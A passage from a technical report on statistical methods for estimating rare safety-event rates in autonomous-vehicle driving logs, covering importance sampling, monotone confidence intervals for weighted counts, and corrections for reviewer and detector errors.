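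Extreme changes can make the estimate useless. Liu suggests using only recent data or giving older data less weight, with the mixture as a more general safeguard. Chen and colleagues suggest monitoring the fitted $\gamma$ to detect when sampling has gone wrong, but they call this an initial step and consider diagnosing sampling quality an open problem.

### Finding failures or measuring their rate

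Engineers need examples of failures to fix, preferably new ones, while managers need to know how often failures happen, and the best sample for one purpose can be useless for the other.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in or merged close to the truck while the researchers added errors to its perceived position. They compared three ways of choosing the errors:

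| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing trains a program by trial and error to cause collisions and rewards it for using likely errors. It was extremely efficient at finding collisions, but they tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far. It found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and the errors behind them were much more likely to occur.

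Only the 2,000 random runs measure the failure rate directly. The 94.6% and 3.1% figures depend on how intensively the method searched for failures, so neither is a failure rate. The random runs produced no failures, which left the engineers with nothing to fix but, by the rule of three, gives an upper bound of 0.15% of runs. That bound applies only to this manoeuvre and to the size of error that the researchers assumed.

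Weighting the results of a targeted search could in principle produce a rate estimate, but only if every kind of failure had a known chance of being selected. Once a search has narrowed to one pattern of failure, it has almost no chance of selecting the others.

### Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), by Waymo researchers, presents a method called BAMS. It first learns where failures are likely from a few dozen simulations, then uses that information for importance sampling.

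They tested it on 44,911 run segments from a public Waymo dataset, each with 32 simulated continuations. For each continuation they calculated the shortest time to collision, or how soon the car would have hit something if nobody had changed course. A segment's score was the 25th percentile of its 32 values. They set the near-accident threshold so that exactly 1% of segments, about 449, fell below it, so they knew the right answer and could check each method against it.

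BAMS uses neural networks to represent each segment as 12 numbers, derived from features such as the road layout and the positions of other road users. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unsimulated segment's score from the scores of similar simulated segments and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. BAMS uses the prediction and its uncertainty to calculate the probability $p_n(x)$ that segment $x$ is a near-accident, given the $n$ simulations so far.

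The uncertainty about one segment is $p_n(x)\,(1-p_n(x))$, which is greatest when the probability $p_n(x)$ is one half. BAMS searches for the simulation expected to reduce the average uncertainty over all segments the most per unit of computation. This favours segments that have uncertain outcomes and resemble many others. The average is an upper limit on the variance of the model's rate estimate, and it takes much less computation than the variance itself, which would require comparing about a billion pairs of segments.

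"Multifidelity" means using rough simulations that need little compute alongside accurate ones that need more. Here an accurate simulation used all 32 continuations and counted as one unit of the simulation budget, while a rough one used 5 and counted as 5/32 of a unit. BAMS used 20 units on random segments and then two batches of 15 units on segments it had chosen, updating the model after each batch.

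Finally, the researchers used the model's probabilities to draw an importance sample of about 2,250 segments, five times the number of near-accidents. They repeated this 200 times and compared BAMS with other ways of scoring the segments. The table gives the share of near-accidents found and the standard deviation of the rate estimate as a percentage of the true rate.

| Method | Near-accidents found | Relative standard deviation |
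|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 4.8% | 37% |
| Scores from a model trained on earlier simulations | 5.1% | 23% |
| Cross-entropy method (repeatedly narrows the search around the worst cases) | 9.6% | 21% |
| BAMS without the rough simulations | 38.8% | 9.8% |
| BAMS | 51.1% | 9.2% |

Sinha and colleagues report that BAMS made ten times as many discoveries as the random baseline, with a variance about 15 times smaller. The variance comparison looks too generous to BAMS. A uniform sample of 2,250 segments would contain about 22 near-accidents and have a relative standard deviation of about 21%, compared with the baseline's 37%. The baseline probably did worse because it used random scores as sampling probabilities, which produces uneven weights for no benefit. BAMS still reduces the variance about fivefold compared with uniform sampling.

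The choice of baseline matters in other fields too. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the conclusions about adaptive sampling changed when it was compared with stratified instead of uniform sampling. The paper advises comparing any adaptive scheme with a simple stratified sample that uses the same scores, and counting the labels used in pilot work. A company considering BAMS should first find out how much it would gain from using a few strata.

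The random draw allowed an unbiased estimate of the rate but found fewer near-accidents. When the researchers instead took the 2,250 or so segments that BAMS ranked highest, they found 80% of the near-accidents, compared with 51% in the random draw. But they couldn't have calculated an unbiased rate from those segments alone, because the other segments would have had no chance of selection.

In BAMS, the researchers sampled in proportion to $p_n(x)^{2.5}$, rather than the $p_n(x)^{0.5}$ given by the square-root rule, because 2.5 gave the lowest variance in their tests. The higher exponent probably helped because a model trained on so few simulations gives safe segments too high a probability and dangerous ones too low. If the true probability is proportional to the fifth power of the model's estimate, its square root is proportional to the estimate to the power of 2.5, which is consistent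 with the rule. A company that didn't already know the answer would have to choose the exponent from earlier data, and might choose a worse one.

BAMS is also harder to apply to the events that need human review. Even at the 1% rate of near-accidents in this test, fewer than a fifth of random 20-segment samples would contain one. The method can still start learning because time to collision is a continuous measure, so fairly close calls can help it find closer ones. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no verdicts limit its use. For traffic jams, software could supply a continuous measure such as the length of the delay, but reviewers would still have to decide whether the car had caused it.

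The final importance sample is not adaptive either, so nothing learned from early draws improves later ones. A company could update its scores as verdicts come in and still get an unbiased estimate, if it fixes the probabilities for each draw before that draw's verdict is known and uses weights that reflect those probabilities. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) builds on research into such estimators, including a method for counting birds that uses the labels so far to update the model that picks the next items to label.

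## Confidence intervals when confirmed events carry unequal weights

Suppose reviewers check every short traffic jam in 1 million miles and confirm 100 of them. Each has a weight of 1, so their rate is 100 IPMM, with a 90% interval of 84 to 118. The reviewers also confirm one long jam that had a 1% chance of review. Its weight is 100, which raises the rate of all jams to 200 IPMM. The lower limit should rise too, but it falls from 84 to 68 with the original Gamma interval, which *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Terres et al.) recommends.

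Chen and colleagues give this example with categories A and B instead of short and long jams. The same thing happened in their case study of real Waymo data.

### Why one more event can lower the limit

The original Gamma method finds the lower limit from a single gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the estimate. The long jam raises the mean from 100 to 200 and the variance from 100 to 100 + 100² = 10,100. The standard deviation rises from 10 to about 100, and a gamma distribution with this mean and standard deviation has 5% of its probability below 68. The method does not use the fact that half of the estimate comes from 100 separate events and is therefore quite well known.

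Particle physicists have the same difficulty when they weight each detected particle by one over its chance of detection. Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, calculate how many equally weighted events would have the same relative uncertainty:

$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 100 short jams are worth 100 events by this formula. Adding the long one reduces the figure to 200²/10,100, or about 4.

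Two narrower variants of the Gamma interval have the same fault. The modified Gamma interval allows for an unseen event of average weight instead of one with the largest weight, and the mid-P interval uses an equal mixture of the distributions that give the lower and upper limits.

| Method | Short jams only (estimate 100) | All jams (estimate 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gamma | 84 to 118 | 68 to 565 |
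| Modified Gamma | 84 to 118 | 68 to 480 |
| Mid-P Gamma | 84 to 118 | 81 to 502 |
| Weighted Gamma | 84 to 118 | 103 to 576 |

The modified interval is also less reliable when weights are uneven. Talih and colleagues tested it on county death rates based on 10 to 19 deaths. Where the weights' standard deviation was more than half their mean, the modified interval reached its stated coverage for only about three quarters of the all-cause rates, while the mid-P interval did so for all of them.

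### Monotonicity

Chen and colleagues call an interval method monotone if both limits rise whenever a new type of event with positive weight is added. They want this property because managers see rates at several levels of detail. If managers read that short jams probably happen at least 84 times per million miles, but that all jams together might happen only 68 times, they will reasonably suspect a mistake.

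A method can lack this property and still have good coverage. The 68 is a valid lower limit for the combined rate, but it is weaker than necessary because the short jams alone support a higher figure. The company could report the larger of the two limits, 84 and 68, but each has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the larger could be too high up to 10% of the time. A method that uses the information properly would be better.

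### The weighted Gamma interval

The weighted Gamma interval gives each weight its own gamma distribution. Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the expected numbers of confirmed short and long jams, so that the rate is $\theta = \lambda_A + 100\lambda_B$. As with the exact Poisson interval, imagine events arriving at an average of one per unit of exposure, and let $T_A(100)$ be the exposure at which the hundredth short jam arrives. Since 100 short jams did occur, $\lambda_A$ is at least $T_A(100)$. Likewise, $\lambda_B$ is at least $T_B(1)$, so

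$$\theta \;\ge\; T_A(100) + 100\,T_B(1)$$

These two waiting times have gamma distributions with shapes 100 and 1. The lower limit is the 5th percentile of their weighted sum, about 103.

For the upper limit, we could allow for one unseen event of each type. But a sample with many different weights would then need many unseen events, and the interval would be far too wide. Chen and colleagues found a way to use just one. Put both types on a single line of exposure, with the short jams first. The hundredth event then falls before $\lambda_A$, and the 102nd would fall after $\lambda_A + \lambda_B$. Writing the rate as $100(\lambda_A+\lambda_B) - 99\lambda_A$ gives

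$$\theta \;<\; 100\,T(102) - 99\,T(100) \;=\; T(100) + 100\,\big[T(102) - T(100)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the waiting time for two more events, namely the long jam that reviewers confirmed and one that they haven't seen. The 95% quantile of the right-hand side is about 576.

In general, if reviewers confirm $x_k$ events of weight $w_k$, the limits are

$$L = q_{0.05}\Big(\sum_k w_k G_k\Big), \qquad U = q_{0.95}\Big(\sum_k w_k G_k + w_{\text{next}}\,G_{\text{next}}\Big)$$

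where $G_k$ has a gamma distribution with shape $x_k$, and $G_{\text{next}}$ has one with shape 1. Adding a new type of event adds a positive amount to every possible value of both sums, so neither limit can fall, provided that $w_{\text{next}}$ doesn't fall either.

The weighted sums have the same means and variances as the original method's gamma distributions, so the two methods usually agree closely. For the stratified snapshot with 24 events adding 0.5 IPMM each and 2 adding 1.5 each, their intervals differ by about 0.1 IPMM at each end.

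The derivation holds the observed counts fixed and treats the waiting times as random, an approach that R. A. Fisher called a fiducial argument. It doesn't prove that the interval has its stated coverage, so the case for the method depends on simulations.

### The exponential bootstrap

When a machine-learning model sets a separate chance of review for every candidate, nearly every confirmed event has its own weight. Each gamma distribution then has shape 1, which makes it an exponential distribution with mean 1. This gives the exponential bootstrap, which calculates a 90% interval from $n$ confirmed events as follows:

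1. Draw $n+1$ independent random numbers $e_1, \dots, e_{n+1}$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Multiply each event's weight by its random number and add up the results: $L^{(b)} = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i e_i$, or zero if there are no events.
3. Add the unseen event: $U^{(b)} = L^{(b)} + w_{\text{next}}\,e_{n+1}$.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The lower limit is the 5% quantile of the $L^{(b)}$ values, and the upper limit is the 95% quantile of the $U^{(b)}$ values.

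If all the weights are equal, this gives the exact Poisson interval times the weight, apart from simulation noise. The running example therefore has the same interval as before, 6.5 to 29.6 IPMM. If the 6 confirmed events still added up to 15 IPMM, but five added 1 IPMM each and the sixth added 10, the interval would be about 4.3 to 53 IPMM, with the next weight also at 10 IPMM.

*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) describes exponential multipliers as part of the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin published in 1981. The Bayesian bootstrap rescales the multipliers to add up to 1 because it estimates an average, but the exponential bootstrap does not rescale them because the number of events is itself uncertain.

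Ten thousand repetitions take little time for one interval but a lot for a large simulation study, so Chen and colleagues also derived a saddlepoint approximation, a formula that gives nearly the same limits without random draws.

### Choosing the next weight

The next weight stands for an event that reviewers might have confirmed but didn't. It affects only the upper limit, and has the most effect when reviewers have confirmed few events. If they have confirmed none, the upper limit is about three times this weight, as in the rule of three.

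The cautious choice is the largest weight that any candidate could have, but this can be very large with importance sampling. In Waymo's case study, reviewers saw less than 1% of the possible sample, so even uniform sampling would have given weights above 100. If a tenth of the reviews were uniform and the rest targeted, the largest possible weight could be over 1,000. If reviewers confirmed no events, the upper limit would then be over 3,000 events.

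Chen and colleagues instead recommend whichever is larger: the heaviest weight observed so far, or the root mean square weight of a confirmed event (the square root of the average squared weight). Candidate $i$ becomes a confirmed event with probability $r_i p_i$, where $r_i$ is its chance of being real and $p_i$ its chance of review. Its weight is then $1/p_i$, so the average squared weight is

$$E[W^2 \mid W>0] = \frac{\sum_i r_i p_i \times 1/p_i^2}{\sum_i r_i p_i} = \frac{\sum_i r_i/p_i}{\sum_i r_i p_i}$$

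The company knows $p_i$ but not $r_i$, so it assumes that the chance of review follows $p_i \propto r_i^\gamma$, which means that $r_i \propto p_i^{1/\gamma}$. It can estimate $\gamma$ from past reviews, or use 0.5 if it believes that sampling was close to the square-root rule. The unknown constant of proportionality cancels out of the fraction. If the company simulated only some of its logs, it weights each simulated segment by one divided by its chance of being simulated.

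The formula gives 3.1 for the earlier sample of 400 reviews under that rule, where high-scoring events had a weight of 1.4 and low-scoring events had a weight of 12. The calculation uses every simulated candidate's chance of review, whether or not anyone reviewed it, so it can account for high-weight events before reviewers have confirmed any.

A wrong value of $\gamma$ can undo this advantage. In the earlier sample of 100 reviews allocated in proportion to $r$, the true value of $\gamma$ is 1. High-scoring events have a weight of 1.5 and low-scoring ones a weight of 117, and the correct root mean square is 9.5. If the company assumed that $\gamma$ is 0.5, it would calculate a root mean square of only 1.8. If reviewers then confirmed 13 high-scoring events and no low-scoring ones, which is a typical result, the company would report an upper limit of 16 IPMM instead of about 25. If they confirmed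 only 12, the company's interval would exclude the true rate of 15.

### Why the Poisson bootstrap is too narrow

Bohm and Zech proposed the Poisson bootstrap for weighted counts. It gives each confirmed event a random number of copies, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and adds up the weights of all the copies. This is repeated many times, and the confidence limits are quantiles of the resulting totals, as in the parametric bootstrap.

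Google uses the Poisson bootstrap widely because, when data are spread over many machines, each machine can set the number of copies of its own records without communicating with the others (Najmi, 2015, *An introduction to the Poisson bootstrap*). Najmi says the method has no practical disadvantage for estimates based on ratios of sums when there are 100 observations or more, but a self-driving company usually has far fewer confirmed events than that.

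The Poisson bootstrap is monotone, but it can only reuse the weights of events that reviewers have confirmed, and it makes no allowance for an unseen event. In the running example, with one event adding 10 IPMM and five adding 1 each, it gives an interval of about 3 to 35 IPMM, compared with 4.3 to 53 from the exponential bootstrap. Like the parametric bootstrap, it gives an interval of zero to zero if reviewers confirm no events.

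Liu found a similar weakness in normal-approximation intervals for YouTube. In an example with 1,000 sampled videos, standard errors were 40% too small on average when the sample included no violations from the low-risk group. Importance sampling makes such samples more likely because it takes fewer videos from that group. For YouTube, Liu prefers the stratified Wilson interval, which adds imaginary observations to each stratum, much as the exponential bootstrap adds an imaginary event.

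Bohm and Zech also describe an improved version of their method. It adjusts the average number of copies until the observed total falls at the desired quantile, which gives exact coverage when all weights are equal. In an example with about 50 events, it moved the 90% interval from 16.0–28.5 to 16.5–28.9. Chen and colleagues tested only the plain version, so their results may understate how well the Poisson bootstrap can perform. But even the improved version can't produce an upper limit above zero when there are no events.

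Najmi gives related records the same random number of copies, so that they rise and fall together. The same approach works with the exponential bootstrap. A self-driving company could use one exponential draw for all the events in a traffic jam, which is equivalent to combining their weights.

### How the intervals performed in simulation

Chen and colleagues simulated about 1 million candidates per million miles, of which one in a thousand was real, so the true rate was 1,000 IPMM. Each candidate had a score drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, centred on 2 for real events and −2 for false alarms. Real events were so rare that even a candidate with a score of 2 had only about a 0.7% chance of being real.

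The experiments varied the share of candidates reviewed from almost nothing to 5%, with 10,000 runs per setting. Under uniform sampling, reviewing 5% would confirm about 50 events. The experiments also tested $\gamma$ at 0.1 (close to uniform), 0.5 (the square-root rule) and 0.9 (greedy). The target coverage was 90%.

At the smallest budgets, the Poisson bootstrap's intervals almost always missed the true rate, mostly because of samples with no confirmed events, but coverage improved as the budget grew. The exponential bootstrap, with the recommended next weight, stayed at or near 90% coverage in most settings. When sampling was greedy, its coverage was too high at the smallest budgets, became somewhat too low as the budget grew, and then recovered quickly. Its intervals were wider than the Poisson bootstrap's, but the difference shrank quickly as reviewers confirmed more events.

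The original Gamma method, adapted to use the same next weight, performed about as well as the exponential bootstrap, so the reason to prefer the bootstrap is its monotonicity rather than better coverage. The adapted mid-P interval performed best when sampling was close to uniform, but it missed the true rate too often when sampling was greedy. Chen and colleagues suggest it as an alternative for companies that don't need monotonicity.

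In those tests the exponential bootstrap used the correct value of $\gamma$, which a real company would have to estimate. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5, it still performed well when sampling was nearly uniform. But when the true value was 0.9, its intervals missed the true rate more than 35% of the time at some budgets between 0.06% and 0.2% of candidates, or roughly 600 to 2,000 reviews per million.

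In tests of sampling rules that weren't proportional to a power of $r$, the exponential bootstrap worked well with a rule that was close to optimal for unlikely candidates but avoided near-certain ones. With a very greedy rule, $p \propto r(1+r)$, no method was reliable until the budget was large enough. A company that samples greedily therefore has to review more or spread its reviews more evenly, because choosing a better interval won't make up for the sampling.

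### Thirty-eight light events and one heavy one

In Waymo's case study, the 38 events in Category A had a total weight of 230.69. Of these, 24 had weights of about 1 or 2. The other 14 had weights from 11 to 20 and made up 87% of the total. The single event in Category B had a weight of 384.69.

The combined estimate should therefore be 615. The paper's results table lists 385, the weight of the Category B event alone. The error seems to affect only that number. For example, the original Gamma method's lower limit of 141 is consistent with a total of 615, while a total of 385 would give a limit of about 20. The table below uses the sums of the weights. All the rates are rescaled, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

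| Method (90% intervals) | Category A (estimate 231) | Both categories (estimate 615) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gamma, adapted | 148 to 468 | 141 to 2,035 |
| Mid-P Gamma, adapted | 155 to 426 | 185 to 1,792 |
| Exponential bootstrap | 149 to 472 | 226 to 2,060 |
| Poisson bootstrap | 149 to 323 | 171 to 1,372 |

The original Gamma method's lower limit falls when Category B is added, as in the example with the jams. The mid-P interval is monotone at 90% confidence, but at 95% its lower limit falls from 141 to 134. Only the two bootstraps are monotone at every confidence level shown in the paper.

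For Category A, the exponential bootstrap's upper limit is 472 and the Poisson bootstrap's is 323. The difference comes mainly from the next weight. Chen and colleagues estimated the root mean square weight at 72.75, over three times the heaviest weight in that category.

Even 72.75 would have been too small if reviewers had missed the Category B event. If the true rates equal the estimates, reviewers would confirm one such event on average and have about a 37% chance of confirming none. With none confirmed, the company would typically have reported an interval close to 149 to 472, well below the true combined rate of 615. This fits the simulations, in which greedy sampling sometimes led to coverage below 90%. The fitted $\gamma$ here was 0.9.

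### What one heavy event can tell a manager

The Category B event supplies 62.5% of the combined estimate. It had only a 0.26% chance of being simulated and reviewed, so either there are many more like it in the logs or the company was lucky to find it. The exact Poisson interval based on this event runs from about 20 to 1,825 events. If the logs held only 20 such events, the chance of finding any would have been about 5%.

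That can still be enough for some decisions. If the company's limit were 200 on this rescaled measure, the software would fail, since even the exponential bootstrap interval starts at 226. The original Gamma interval starts at 141, so it would not have shown whether the software was over the limit. If the limit were 500, neither interval could show this.

The US National Center for Health Statistics (2023) considers a rate reliable only if its effective sample size is at least 10 and its 95% interval is no wider than 160% of the rate. By the formula for equivalent events, the 38 events in Category A count as about 17, but all 39 together count as only 2.5. The combined 95% interval from the exponential bootstrap runs from 202 to 2,379, a width of about 350% of the estimate. The combined estimate therefore fails both criteria, while Category A narrowly fails only the width limit, at 168%.

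*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023) allows a rate that fails the test to be published if readers can interpret it properly in context. That seems the better policy for safety events too, because withholding the combined rate would also hide the existence of a poorly sampled type of failure. The company should report Category A and Category B separately as well as together, so that managers can see where the uncertainty comes from.

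Dropping the heavy event as an outlier would bias the estimate downward, because the rare samples that contain such an event make up for the many that don't. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a more careful way to limit very large weights. The method removes the few samples from poorly explored conditions and widens the interval to allow for what they might have contributed. For a rate of driving events, that allowance could be very large unless the company had other evidence about how common the events are.

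The more useful response is to check the verdict and then collect better data. If the reviewers were wrong about this event, the estimate would drop from 615 to 231, so the company's best experts should review it again. The company could then draw a new sample in which candidates like this one are ten times as likely to be reviewed. If the rate of such events is about 385, reviewers would confirm about 10 of them, each with a weight of 38.5. The interval for Category B would then narrow from 20–1,825 to about 210–650.

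The new estimate for Category B should leave out the original event. The company would take the extra sample because it had found that event, and samples that contain a heavily weighted event overestimate the rate on average.

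## Reviewer errors and events the detectors miss

Waymo's estimates and confidence intervals assume perfect reviewers and a perfect detector, but in practice both make mistakes.

### How mistakes change the estimate

Let $N$ be the true number of events in the driving, $d$ the detector's recall and $r_t$ the share of true events that Tier $t$ keeps. Let $F$ be the number of false alarms that Tier 3 would wrongly confirm under complete review. The estimated number of events then averages

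$$E[\hat N] = N\,d\,r_1 r_2 r_3 + F$$

The estimate in the running example is 30 events. If each of the three tiers keeps 95% of true events, together they keep 85.7%, so the true number is about 30/0.857 = 35 and the rate is 17.5 IPMM instead of 15. If the detector also misses a tenth of events, the true number is about 39.

Tier 1 rejects so many candidates that even a small error rate among its rejections can hide many events. Under complete review, it would reject about 3,400 candidates. If 0.5% of those were real events, Tier 1 would have missed 17, and the total would be 47 (23.5 IPMM) instead of 30, so more than a third of the true events would be lost.

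Wrong confirmations raise the estimate. About 90 false candidates would reach Tier 3, and if its reviewers confirm 5% of them, those errors add 4.5 events.

More review doesn't correct for reviewer errors or events the detectors miss. Suppose the company completes the review and confirms 30 events, but Tier 1 has rejected 17 real ones. The exact 90% interval is 10.8 to 20.3 IPMM, which excludes the true figure of 23.5. The wider interval from the partial review, 6.5 to 29.6, contained it. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, found a similar problem in simulations of content moderation. Targeted sampling made estimates much more precise but could bias them when the classifier's error rates didn't suit the rarity of the events.

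### The low-prevalence effect

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it matters here because reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms.

*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed five online experiments with dashcam clips of real roads. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 saw each clip for a third of a second and decided whether it showed a hazard that required immediate action to avoid a collision. The first four experiments had 16 participants each, and every participant did one session in which half of the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. The last experiment had 32 participants and used hazard rates of 10% and 1%.

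Viewers missed hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare. The table shows how many percentage points rarity added to the miss rate for the quarter of hazards that 48 other drivers rated least dangerous and the quarter they rated most dangerous.

| Experiment | Least dangerous quarter | Most dangerous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers learned after every clip whether they were right | +32 | +12 |
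| Viewers could correct an answer before learning the result | +37 | +6 |
| Viewers learned only about hazards they had missed | +25 | +4 |
| Viewers never learned the result | +9 | +6 |
| Hazards in 10% or 1% of clips | +20 | +12 |

Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. In the last experiment, for example, each person saw only about six hazards in the 1% session. But with full feedback the effect was clear at every level of danger, and viewers missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. Warning people about the effect beforehand did not change it.

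People seem to miss rare events mainly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting them. Mistaken key presses probably contribute too, since letting people correct their answers helped most with the most dangerous hazards.

### Would trained reviewers do the same?

The miss rates themselves don't apply to trained reviewers, who can replay a log and check the car's sensor data. The viewers were ordinary drivers who saw each clip for a third of a second.

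The effect itself probably carries over, since Song and Wolfe cite similar findings from medical imaging and airport baggage screening, where training is standard and people often have more time. The extra time may not help if people don't use it. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, people who search for rare targets decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer objects in each image.

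In the running example, about 0.75% of the candidates at Tier 1 are true events, compared with 5% at Tier 2 and 25% at Tier 3. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of warning sounds for drivers, notes that the effect tends to grow as targets become rarer. Tier 1, whose rejections are final, is therefore the most exposed to the effect.

Tier 1 reviewers are told to escalate doubtful cases, which offers some protection. They escalate 15% of what they see, so escalating is not rare for them. This protection would weaken if managers pressed them to escalate less.

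Feedback could make Tier 1 reviewers miss more true events. Higher tiers can easily tell Tier 1 reviewers about their false alarms, but the reviewers learn about true events they rejected only if someone audits the rejections. Reviewers who hear only about their false alarms will probably become more reluctant to escalate.

The effect could also exaggerate a software improvement. Suppose a new version halves the number of events from 30 to 15, and reviewers keep 90% of the events from the old version but only 80% from the new one. The estimate would drop from 27 to 12, which is 56% instead of 50%.

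### Planted cases and second reviewers

A company can add known true events to the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers escalate. If Tier 1 escalates all 60 of 60 planted events, the company can be 95% confident that Tier 1 escalates at least 95% of events like those. The company has to leave the planted events out of the rate calculation.

Planting also makes events less rare, though not by much. Adding 60 planted events to Tier 1's 2,000 candidates would raise the share of true events from 0.75% to about 3.6%. In the dashcam experiments, viewers missed far more hazards at a similar prevalence (4%) than at 50%. Reaching 50% would take nearly 2,000 planted events and double Tier 1's work.

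The planted events must also resemble the ones that reviewers miss. A company can plant only events that somebody has already found. These are probably easier to recognize than average, so the test will tend to overstate how many real events reviewers keep.

In double review, a second person checks the same candidate without seeing the first verdict. If two reviewers each keep 80% of true events, their mistakes are independent, and either can escalate, then together they keep 96%. But if 15% of true events look harmless to everyone, adding reviewers with the same training cannot raise the figure above 85%. In the running example, the second reviewer would need to check only the 1,700 rejections.

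The best rule for combining verdicts depends on the tier. Letting either of two reviewers escalate a case suits Tier 1. At Tier 3, if each expert independently judges 95% of cases correctly, that rule would raise the share of false candidates confirmed from 5% to almost 10%. A majority vote of three experts works better there, because it confirms 99.3% of true events and only 0.7% of false candidates.

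Letting people change their answers takes fewer resources but isn't reliable. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes one experiment in which the option eliminated the low-prevalence effect and later work in which it barely helped with difficult searches. Researchers have also tried false feedback and different rewards but haven't settled on a best remedy.

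### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a company knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct the estimate. Suppose a share $p$ of candidates are true events. Reviewers confirm a share $r$ of the true ones and wrongly confirm a share $f$ of the false ones, so the share they confirm is

$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Tier 3 confirmed 6 of the 24 candidates it reviewed, so $q = 0.25$. If $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, the corrected share is 0.20/0.90 = 22.2%. Applying this share to the 120 candidates that would reach Tier 3 under complete review gives 26.7 events (13.3 IPMM) instead of 30.

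The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Suppose the company estimated $f$ by giving its experts 40 known false alarms, of which they confirmed 2. The 90% interval for $f$ runs from 0.9% to 15%, and across that range the corrected number of events falls from 31 to 15. Having only 6 confirmed events adds further uncertainty.

False confirmations matter most when true events are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, Pinterest, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items are true events and reviewers wrongly confirm 0.1% of the rest, so about half of the confirmed items are false.

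Reviewing in tiers reduces this problem. Suppose a single ter had reviewed all 4,000 candidates and confirmed 0.75% of them. If it kept every true event but wrongly confirmed 0.7% of false candidates, the corrected estimate would be only 2 events, and at 0.8%, the estimate would be negative. The correction is much more stable at Tier 3 because the lower tiers have raised the share of candidates that are true events to about a quarter.

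Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured share, which would be 2.5% at Tier 3. They also advise measuring the error rates on a sample drawn the same way as the main one, because mistakes may be more common among heavily weighted items.

The Rogan-Gladen correction at Tier 3 can't recover events that never reached that tier. Finding them requires reviewing what Tiers 1 and 2 rejected and what the detector never flagged.

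### Auditing the rejections

In an audit of rejected candidates, experts recheck a random sample of them. Suppose experts recheck 200 of Tier 1's rejections and agree with every one. By the rule of three, up to 3/200 = 1.5% of rejections could still be real events. Tier 1 would reject 3,400 candidates under complete review, so it could miss up to 51 events, and the audit result is consistent with a total as high as 81 events instead of 30.

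An audit of this size could easily miss a serious problem. If 0.5% of rejections were real, as in the earlier example, the experts would find one on average but would have a 37% chance of finding none. If they found one, the best estimate would be 17 missed events, with a 90% interval from about 1 to 81.

| Rejections rechecked, all correct | Upper bound on missed events (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
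| 200 | 51 |
| 600 | 17 |
| 1,700 | 6 |

The last row would mean repeating all the work that Tier 1 has done so far. (The bounds treat 3,400 as large compared with the sample, which makes the last one somewhat too high.)

The company can find more mistakes by rechecking the rejections with the highest detector scores, but this does little to lower the upper bound. If experts recheck the 400 highest-scoring rejections plus a random 200 of the other 3,000 and find no errors, there could still be 45 missed events among the rest.

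The experts are also prone to the low-prevalence effect, missing real events because hardly any of the rejected cases contain one. Mixing in some known true events would show whether the experts still catch them.

### Auditing driving that nobody flagged

Events that the detector missed are even harder to check for. If reviewers watch 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged miles and find no events, the rate of missed events could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 miles, or 3,000 IPMM, by the rule of three. That is 200 times the estimated rate in the running example.

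Lowering the bound to 15 IPMM would take 200,000 clean miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is over 6,600 hours of footage, or more than three years' work for one person watching in real time.

A looser detector setting makes the search more efficient. Suppose it flags 20,000 extra stretches and experts review a random 2,000 of them. If they find no events, the 20,000 stretches contain at most about 30 events, or 15 IPMM. The company would have to review 200,000 miles of footage to get the same bound without the detector. However, the bound from the 2,000 short clips covers only events that the looser setting can detect. If the software fails to perceive a closed lane, both settings may miss the event.

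Finding a missed event creates a different problem, because each one has a very large weight. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring* when they tested TriDrive, a system that warns inattentive drivers. They sampled heavily from moments when a warning system had raised an alert and took only 40 clips from the remaining driving. For driving with automated assistance switched on, the weighted sample contained 33 events. The five from moments without an alert accounted for 99.7% of the total weight, and one alone accounted for 42.5%.

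The estimated recall therefore depended almost entirely on which of those five events a system had caught. One version of TriDrive had an estimated recall of 0% at one alert threshold and 41% at another, with a 95% interval of 0% to 93% for the higher figure. Wang and colleagues concluded that they needed more labelled clips from the background driving. They had planned to use two independent raters but replaced them with a committee that gave each clip one agreed label, so they couldn't estimate how often raters would have disagreed.

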